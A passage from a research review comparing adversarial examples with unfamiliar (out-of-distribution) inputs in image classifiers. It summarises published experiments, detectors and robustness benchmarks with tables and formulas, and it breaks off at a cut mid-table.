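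Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the linear account. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as images get larger, the original score w·x and the attack's effect on it both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Although the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels, the changes needed to make each classifier misclassify 99% of the digits looked equally strong.

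They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. Changing an image in the direction of the classifier's weights turns a black right half white, so the image's true class changes too.

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts until it lies very close to the data. It can tilt this way along directions in which the training images hardly vary, because this barely affects accuracy on familiar images. Their objection counts against the claim that linearity and many dimensions are enough to cause adversarial examples, but not against the comparison between matched and random signs. They also agree that an image close to a boundary can withstand random noise because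 few directions lead straight to the boundary.

### Noise as an input

In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear account to what they called rubbish class examples, inputs that a person would not place in any of the training classes. They tested MNIST classifiers on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and a CIFAR-10 classifier on 1,000, counting an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

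| Classifier | Errors on noise | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, deep network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, radial-basis network | 0% | none wrong |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Unlike softmax probabilities, separate outputs can all be low at once. Using them reduced the error rate by about 30 points, to 68%. The remaining errors must have some other cause.

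At first sight, these results conflict with the claim that random signs have little effect. The difference is the size of the noise. In the linear example, the movement of the score depends on both the size of the change and how well its signs match the weights:

| Change to each value | Signs | Typical movement of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | Matched to the weights | 10.5 |
| 0.007 | Random | 0.03 |
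| 1 | Random | 3.9 |

An adversarial example uses a tiny change aligned almost perfectly with the model's weights, while strong noise has a moderate effect because it is large. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attributed both problems to linear behaviour in many dimensions. They noted that linear models give more extreme predictions far from the training data, which Hein and colleagues later proved for ReLU networks. The MNIST noise was far from the training data, since about two-thirds of the values in standard Gaussian noise fall outside the valid range for pixels.

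The radial-basis network's low confidence on both kinds of input supports the idea of a common cause. It made no errors on noise. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. However, radial-basis networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions to resist attack left high error rates even on the training set.

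Fixing a network's errors on unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily protect it from adversarial examples, even if both problems have the same cause. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but they could still fool it by taking one gradient step from a noise image. They could also use a single step to steer the prediction towards a chosen class. On plain noise, about half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors were "frog" and none were "airplane". After one step towards a chosen class, the network gave that class at least 50% confidence on 75.3% of noise images on average, and on 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class.

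### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched more thoroughly for images that people cannot recognise but classifiers label with high confidence. They used LeNet, a small digit classifier, and AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs:

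1. Keep the best image found so far for each class, starting from random images.
2. Pick one of these images and alter it at random.
3. Run the classifier on the result. If it scores higher for any class than that class's current best image, it takes that image's place.
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of generations.

One version of the algorithm altered pixels independently and produced images like television static. The other altered a small mathematical function that generated the whole image, and produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

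| Classifier | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static was much less effective on ImageNet, but it still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A separate method, which followed the gradient towards a chosen class, produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

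Many of the patterned images contained something typical of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the algorithm needed to produce only features that distinguish a class from the others, not a complete object. Different networks shared some of these features. When they retrained the ImageNet classifier from a different random start, the two copies gave the same label to about 64% of the fooling images. Only 6% received at least 99% confidence from both copies, so many of the images also depended on quirks of one network.

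Training the classifier to recognise fooling images as an extra class did not fix the problem. For MNIST, the researchers added 6,000 of them as an eleventh class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. They repeated this for 15 rounds, adding 1,000 images each time. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the algorithm still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

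For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with 9,000 patterned images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class. Median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that retraining worked better here because the patterns are easier to tell apart from natural photographs than from handwritten digits.

The improvement may be narrow, though. The retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 pictures that people could recognise, made by the same kind of generator. It had therefore learned to recognise the generator's style, which might not help against fooling images from another source.

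Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. It divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region for "starfish" can extend far beyond any photograph of a starfish. Images deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling a starfish. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y), from which it can calculate p(x), the probability of the input. It could then discount a confident label on an image with very low p(x).

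They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time could not handle such complex images. Other evidence was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked a generative model with a test error of only 0.88% on MNIST, and it misclassified 97.5% of the altered digits. However, that experiment tested how the model labelled the altered digits, not whether they had a low p(x). By 2018, Hein and colleagues could cite a more direct problem for the proposal, which was that generative models in several studies had assigned high probability density to inputs unlike their training data.

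Fooling images share features with both unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples, so they fit neither category. They have no correct label, like a bicycle shown to an animal classifier, and may look nothing like the training data. But like adversarial examples, they are found by searching for inputs that fool a particular network.

### How researchers divided the problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists unfamiliar inputs under accidents and attacks under security, one of several "related problems". Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that many of these problems overlap with accidents, and they present the division as a way to organise research, not as a claim about how networks fail.

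Hendrycks and Gimpel give the distinction even less attention in their 2017 baseline paper. They set adversarial examples aside as out of scope in a footnote that points to their separate paper on attacks, and they do not argue at length for separating the two problems. In fact, their introduction cites work on adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues as evidence that classifiers often fail silently when the data change.

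Some researchers separated the two problems because they thought attacks received too much attention. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) observes that many papers had begun to use "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. It contrasts this with speech recognition, where researchers focused on street noise, background chatter and wind because these are always present and still cause errors.

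Hein and colleagues, also in 2018, call adversarial examples "a related but different problem" from overconfidence far from the training data. They offer little argument for this beyond a definition, and their remedy borrows from defences against adversarial attacks. They first trained networks to be uncertain about noise images, but the networks could still be highly confident about slightly altered versions of them. They then altered each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel, to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to be uncertain about the result.

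### Five differences

None of these papers makes a full case for separation, but together they suggest five differences. The table includes fooling images because they show which differences always occur together.

| | Unfamiliar input | Adversarial example | Fooling image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Usually an ordinary change in the world | A search for an error | A search for high confidence |
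| Distance from training data | Often large | Small in pixel values | Usually large |
| Usual measure | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Highest confidence found |
| Right response | Abstain if no label fits | Keep the original label | Abstain |
| Source adapts to the defence | No | It can | It can |

An input's origin does not always show whether it is adversarial. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker can use an unaltered input that the classifier already gets wrong. If a classifier is 95% accurate, someone who tries 20 ordinary photographs should find about one error without altering any of them. The same paper found no real-world cases in which an attacker needed a change too small for people to notice. An attacker may therefore prefer a natural-looking unfamiliar input to an altered familiar one.

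How far an adversarial example is from the training data depends on how distance is measured. An adversarial photograph can be almost identical to its original pixel by pixel, but Tanay and Griffin's account suggests that the change may lie in directions where real photographs hardly vary. A change of 0.01 is small in a direction where clean images typically vary by 0.5, but large in one where they vary by 0.001. Measured relative to this typical variation, an adversarial example can be far from the training data.

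The difference between average and worst-case loss is more precise. On a new distribution Q, the average loss is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

For attacks on inputs from the training distribution P that change no value by more than ε, the worst-case loss is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + η), y) ]

where ‖η‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The average loss counts each input in proportion to how often it occurs. The worst-case loss counts only the most damaging allowed change to each input, however rare. If one in every 1,000 possible changes to a photograph causes an error, average accuracy over those changes is 99.9% and worst-case accuracy is zero.

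*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) uses this distinction to define its tests. Its ImageNet-C collection contains 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to approximate what cameras encounter in practice. A network can have high average accuracy on these corruptions even if an attacker could cause an error on every image.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on small random changes gave it almost no protection against adversarial changes of the same maximum size. Without special training, their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on digits with random noise left that error rate at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another, whereas training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

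The worst case also matters for unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained against the most misleading noise they could find near each noise image, and Nguyen and colleagues searched for the unrecognisable images that classifiers labelled with the highest confidence. Researchers can measure a classifier's average or worst-case loss on either familiar or unfamiliar data.

A classifier should abstain on inputs from new classes but give an adversarial example its original label. The correct response therefore distinguishes adversarial examples from new classes, but not from covariate shift, because a dog photographed at night also keeps its label.

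Abstaining can also be a reasonable response to an attack if the classifier can recognise one. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system facing unfamiliar inputs could act cautiously, ask a human for help, or gather more information, for example by moving closer to someone speaking in a noisy room. A system that detects an attack could respond in much the same way and avoid the harder task of recovering the correct label.

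That task may not be much harder after all. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a detector that reliably handles changes up to size ε could build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2. Given a suspicious image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search will succeed if the detector accepts clean images, because the original clean image is within range. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where the detector should accept only correctly classified images.

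The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof gives a way to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be far more robust than any that existed.

The clearest difference is that an attacker can adapt to a defence. Fog does not change when an engineer installs a fog detector. An evaluation on fog still needs to describe the fog, but an error rate measured on a representative sample of foggy photographs should remain a reasonable estimate for similar fog. An attacker who learns about a detector can look for inputs that pass it, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires every defence to come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, researchers may have no experiment that could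 prove the defence wrong.

### The companion paper as a test

Hendrycks and Gimpel's separate paper on attacks, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), provides a way to check their division between unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples. They tried three detectors, two of which closely resemble methods in their baseline paper.

The new one uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which training images vary and ranks them from most variable to least. The first few components capture broad patterns of light and dark, while the last capture fine detail that hardly differs between real images. The detector works in three steps:

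1. Express the image as one coefficient for each component.
2. Divide each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data, so that coefficients of clean images have a similar spread.
3. Calculate the variance of the lowest-ranked coefficients, and flag the image if it is unusually high.

If clean images vary by only 0.001 along a low-ranked component, an attack that moves an image by 0.01 along it produces a coefficient of about 10 after the division. The researchers tested the detector on images from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and from an attack that takes many small steps. Tiny-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

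| Images | AUROC, single-step attack | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These results fit Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that attacks exploit directions in which the data barely vary. They also weaken the argument from distance, because the altered images were close to the originals in pixel values but statistically abnormal. For the single-step attack, every altered image had a variance more than ten standard deviations above the average for clean images.

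On MNIST, the gap was more than ten billion standard deviations, which suggests a peculiarity of the dataset. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the gap is probably this large because the background pixels of a clean digit are exactly zero, and an attack usually changes them. A detector that relies on this could work on MNIST but be of little use on photographs.

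The second detector applies the idea behind MSP to attacks by measuring how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform, which gives results similar to using the top probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it easily caught attacks that stopped when confidence in the wrong class reached about 50%, since clean images usually score higher. An attacker can avoid detection by continuing until the probabilities look normal. When they required the attack to do this on CIFAR-10, it still succeeded for 63 to 83% of images, depending on how closely the probabilities had to match those of clean images. The total change to the image, measured as a distance, grew to between 2.5 and 6.6 times that of the original attack.

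The third detector reconstructs a digit from the classifier's logits and a compressed version of the image, then compares the result with the original. Like the baseline paper's abnormality module, it treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an abnormal input. It separated clean MNIST digits from attacked ones with an AUROC of 96.2%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax probabilities and reconstruction errors to detect both unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples. They also wrote that general work on detecting unfamiliar inputs or errors "may transfer directly to this adversarial setting". This is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of the two problems, at least in the signals used to detect them.

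The two papers differ mainly in how they tested the detectors. In the baseline paper, the noise and unfamiliar images did not depend on the detector. In the companion paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also adapted some attacks to the detector. For the principal-component detector, they searched for adversarial images whose low-ranked coefficients had a normal variance. They found none on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

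They conceded that the softmax detector "can already be bypassed" and that future attacks might defeat the other two. They suggested combining several imperfect detectors, so that an attacker would have to make more conspicuous changes to get past all of them. Wiyatno and colleagues report that such detectors later failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

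## Whether robustness to one problem carries over to the other

Adversarial training, the usual defense against adversarial examples, trains a network on attacked images with their original labels. It also makes networks much more accurate on noisy images, but it makes them less accurate on foggy ones and does little for most natural changes in photographs. If adversarial examples and errors on unfamiliar inputs had a single cause that this training removed, it would also help with fog, new cameras and unusual photographs.

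### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples should surprise nobody who knows how often classifiers fail on noisy images. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel makes a classifier err on a fraction μ of tries. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

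d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the probit, or bell-curve position, of μ. For an error rate of 1% the position is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which puts a typical noisy version 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, away from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than that. Even if only one noisy image in a million caused an error, the nearest error would still be just 0.48 away.

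Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still held for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction.

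A theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape links errors in noise to adversarial examples. If a fraction μ of an image's versions with Gaussian noise are errors, and μ is below half, then at least half of those noisy versions lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Protecting noisy images from small adversarial changes therefore requires making errors in noise extremely rare. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image itself, so a network can become more robust around clean images without improving in noise. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to clean digits but was no better on noisy ones, because its boundary was far from flat.

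Researchers can use this connection to quickly check new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### Corruptions that adversarial training helps and harms

Among distribution shifts, the geometric argument applies best to Gaussian noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarial training on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, averaging accuracy over five levels of severity.

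| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 87% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 85% |
| Snow | 85% | 83% |
| Brightness altered | 95% | 87% |
| Contrast altered | 82% | 77% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 81% |

Whether this is an overall improvement depends on the measure. Average accuracy rose by four points. But many researchers divide the error on each corruption by an ordinary network's error before averaging, and by that measure adversarial training was 8% worse than ordinary training. Fog explains much of the difference, because the error there nearly tripled, from 10% to 27%. Ford and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier in their own networks, where accuracy on the most severe contrast change fell from 86% to 55%.

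Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. High-frequency changes to an image vary from one pixel to the next, like noise, while low-frequency changes vary gradually across the image, like fog. They added one wave pattern at a time to the test images and recorded the errors. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones, which suggests it had learned to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns.

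Results from a simpler intervention support this. Filtering fine detail out of a network's inputs, without adversarial training, raised accuracy on glass blur to 88% and lowered accuracy on fog to 82%.

But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, but accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that large evaluations have since contradicted several explanations that attribute robustness to a bias towards certain kinds of feature.

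AutoAugment performed best in the comparison, with 86% accuracy on average and 95% on fog. It uses a varied mixture of ordinary image transformations, which its designers had tuned for accuracy on clean images, and involves no adversarial attacks.

### Photographs that nobody has altered

All of those corruptions were computer-generated changes to existing images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to such changes predicts robustness to new, unmodified photographs. The study covered 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness.

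Better models usually do better everywhere, so the researchers had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a line to the models with ordinary training, as Miller and colleagues later did on more datasets, and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts 75% accuracy on new photographs for a model that scores 85% on familiar ones, and 65% for a model that scores 76%. If a training method lowers a model's familiar accuracy from 85% to 76% and the model then scores 68% on the new photographs, the method's effective robustness is +3 points, because 68% is 3 points above the line's prediction. But the model's accuracy on the new photographs has fallen 7 points, from 75% to 68%. Taori and colleagues call this direct change relative robustness, and a method is useful only if both measures are positive.

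On ImageNet-V2, the close copy of the original test set, resistance to attack was essentially uncorrelated with effective robustness (−0.05). Robustness to artificial corruptions had only a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.24.

Adversarial training helped with one kind of natural change. Two of the test sets group video frames with their near-identical neighbours and score a model on the worst frame in each group, which makes them the natural tests most like an attack. Adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness on one set and +4.9 on the other. But this gain did not make up for their lower general accuracy. Among ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary versions were still the better choice.

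ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, was an exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of +22.7 points there and a relative robustness of +5.7. So adversarial robustness can carry over to natural shifts, but a high score against attacks is a poor reason to expect it. In 2020 the only approach that helped on several natural shifts was training on much more varied data, and the gains were often small. On ImageNet-V2, the best such model reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

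### Useful features that are easy to alter

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that ordinary images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label. Networks learn to use these patterns because training rewards them for using anything predictive. An attacker can then change the patterns without changing what a person sees. On this account, an attacked image contains features that the network learned in training, so adversarial examples are not just another effect of unfamiliarity.

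To test this, the researchers built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". It still looks like a dog.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images only, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

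When the researchers chose the new class at random, a network trained on this set scored 63.3% on the ordinary test set, where guessing gives 10%. A person would learn nothing useful from the same set. In a harder version, each class had a fixed substitute, so all dogs were labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs cats, but the trained network scored 43.7%. A network trained normally scored 95.3%.

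The changes that fooled the first classifier must therefore have contained information about real cats. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that attacked digits produced stronger internal features than ordinary digits, while most unfamiliar inputs produced weaker ones. An unfamiliar image often gives a network too little evidence, while an attacked image can give it strong evidence for the wrong class.

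The two kinds of error arise differently, but they appear to share an origin. In the shape-and-colour example, colour predicted the label perfectly until someone reversed the relationship, and a non-robust feature is just as reliable until someone attacks it. In both cases, the training loss did not favour the feature that would still predict the label after the change.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. They cite a way to construct adversarial examples that contain no useful features and that a network cannot learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, arguing that a network should also be able to learn good representations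 from truly useful features alone. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature an attacker can easily change may still survive blur or compression.

This is consistent with the work of Ford and colleagues. They use geometry to predict how close the nearest error is, and Ilyas and colleagues offer an account of what lies in the direction of that error.

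### One score for both kinds of input

Detection offers another test. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used one score for both problems, based on how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest training class. The detector combines scores from several layers, and the researchers tuned the weight of each layer on examples of what it should catch. They then tried tuning it only on images from the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack. These are the AUROC figures for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

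| Images to detect | Tuned on the same kind of image | Tuned on the single-step attack only |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| Photographs of scenes | 98.2% | 82.3% |
| Single-step attack | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepFool attack | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 91.8% | 91.0% |

A detector trained only on attacked images still beat maximum softmax probability on both unfamiliar sets, where the latter scored 79.5% and 75.8%. So attacked and unfamiliar images affect the network's internals in partly similar ways. The effects aren't identical, because the detector lost about 14 to 16 points on unfamiliar images and at most a few on the other attacks. The loss was smaller for a CIFAR-10 network, whose detector fell from 99.1% to 95.5% on house numbers.

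The attacks in this experiment targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can also alter an unfamiliar image until it passes as familiar, or alter a familiar one until the system rejects it. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), a later paper, concludes that detection methods are vulnerable to such attacks.

### Unfamiliar inputs optimised for high confidence

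An image of noise that someone has altered to raise a classifier's confidence belongs to both problems at once. Hein and colleagues developed two training methods for such inputs. The simpler one, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), works like this:

1. Make noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random. Blur the results and restore the contrast, so that they contain some broad patterns.
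2. Fill half of each training batch with noise images and half with ordinary ones.
3. Lower the usual cross-entropy loss on the ordinary images, and lower the classifier's top probability on the noise.

The quantity that training minimises is

average cross-entropy on training images + λ × E[ maxₖ log pₖ(Z) ]

where Z is a noise image, pₖ(Z) is the probability the classifier gives to class k, and λ sets the weight of the noise term (1 in these experiments). If the cat, dog and horse classifier gives noise a top probability of 67%, the noise term is log 0.67, or −0.40. Its lowest possible value is log ⅓, or −1.10, when all three classes are equally likely.

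Adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the worst image nearby:

average cross-entropy on training images + λ × E[ max over ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ ε of maxₖ log pₖ(u) ]

Here u is an altered version of Z in which no pixel has changed by more than ε = 0.3. For each noise image, 40 gradient steps search for the version with the highest confidence, and training then lowers the confidence there. The final test used 200 steps, to make the attack stronger than anything in training. These are the average confidence figures for CIFAR-10 networks:

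| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors | 100% | 100% | 63% |

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but the network remained almost completely vulnerable to noise altered to raise its confidence. ACET fixed this weakness without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. Neither method changed the results on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images far more than noise does.

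The last row tests transfer directly. ACET does not train on adversarial examples, yet it lowered confidence on them, which Hein and colleagues call "to some extent unexpected". They suggest that adversarial examples lie slightly outside the set of natural images and so are also unfamiliar inputs. The benefit for detection varied by network. With confidence as the detection score, AUROC on the attacked images rose from 3% to 51%, which is only about as good as guessing. It reached 78% for the network trained on house numbers and 27% for the one trained on CIFAR-100.

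The theorem about inputs that move away without limit also still applies to networks trained with ACET. For CIFAR-10, the median factor by which random noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but it remained finite. After the researchers moved the scaled images back into the valid range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for the house-number network.

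### Guarantees of low confidence

A search that finds no confident image may have missed one. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore replaces the search with a calculation that covers every allowed change. The method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single values. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on confidence for all images within the allowed change, and training pushes that limit down.

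Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained useful limits on the network's confidence even for kinds of unfamiliar image not used in training, and lost little accuracy. Guarantees against ordinary adversarial examples usually reduce accuracy a lot. The difference is probably that a network only has to be uncertain near a noise image, whereas near a photograph of a cat it has to keep answering "cat" while still telling cats from dogs.

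Other researchers have looked for guarantees that reduce performance less or apply more widely. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) adds estimates of how densely training data and outside data fill each region, which guarantees low confidence far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* limits confidence around individual unfamiliar images while maintaining high test accuracy and strong ordinary detection. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends certification to standard detectors. It also reports that ACET reduces accuracy on familiar data, a drop that Hein and colleagues did not see in their own tests.

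A certificate of this kind covers only the neighbourhood of the image it was computed for. It doesn't cover unfamiliar images elsewhere or familiar images that an attacker has altered so that the system rejects them. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* also found that certified methods performed worse than adversarial training when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, a common limit in such tests.

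Robustness to small changes may help identify unfamiliar inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this idea to existing detection scores, with mixed results. On one robustly trained CIFAR-100 network, the method raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 79% to 81% when the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, but lowered it from 75% to 70% when they were handwritten digits.

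### "Adversarial" photographs

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues call unaltered photographs "adversarial" because of how they selected them. They collected many photographs and kept those on which a model failed.

The photographs in ImageNet-A come from public websites and cover 200 ImageNet classes. Its creators first removed every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and any for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated misclassifications, and 80 after the hand selection. The finished set has 7,500 images, all with a correct ImageNet label.

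ImageNet-O contains 2,000 photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so none of the available labels is right. The researchers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet class with high confidence. ImageNet-A is an example of what the field calls covariate shift, while ImageNet-O is an example of semantic shift. Both datasets exclude the easy cases.

Models other than the one used for filtering also failed. A DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, where the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. On ImageNet-O, the maximum softmax probability of a newly trained ResNet-50 had an AUPR of 16.2%, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

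These scores come from images selected for being hard, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the first filter, and the model had recognised most of the rest. Taori and colleagues also found that ImageNet-A was hard mainly for models no better than the ResNet-50 used to filter it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

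Adversarial training did not help on ImageNet-A. It lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%, though both figures are so low that the difference means little. Better model designs made a much larger difference, with one vision transformer reaching 28.2%. The word "adversarial" is still used broadly. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), for example, evaluates vision-language models under "natural adversarial scenarios".

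### Newer models

Some inputs that were unfamiliar to earlier models are familiar to large modern ones. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that training images collected from across the web already include the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, so a high score there no longer shows that a model trained on them can handle something new. The paper introduces six artificial corruptions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. Broad training data can make corruptions such as fog familiar, but not attacks, because an attacker computes a new change for each model.

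A model can perform well under common corruptions and very poorly under adversarial attacks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several small models trained on little data. ZACH-ViT, a compact vision transformer, kept 92% of its clean performance under common corruptions but only 18% under projected gradient descent, an adversarial attack. Another model, ABMIL, kept 96% and 30%, though its clean performance was lower. The comparison doesn't test whether treating one weakness would help the other.

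Ordinary corruptions can sharply reduce accuracy even when no attacker chooses them. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested vision-language models in 133 settings, each combining a type of corruption with a level of severity. On one set of questions about images, most of the mild settings changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point, but a few reduced it sharply. One model, InternVL3.5-4B, lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 13 of the 133 settings. An average over all the settings would largely hide these losses.

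### Which parts of the separation hold

Whether an input has a correct label can vary independently of how someone chose it. Classifying inputs on both dimensions therefore fits the evidence better than the early papers' two separate categories, "unfamiliar" and "adversarial."

| How the input was chosen | A correct label exists | No label fits |
|---|---|---|
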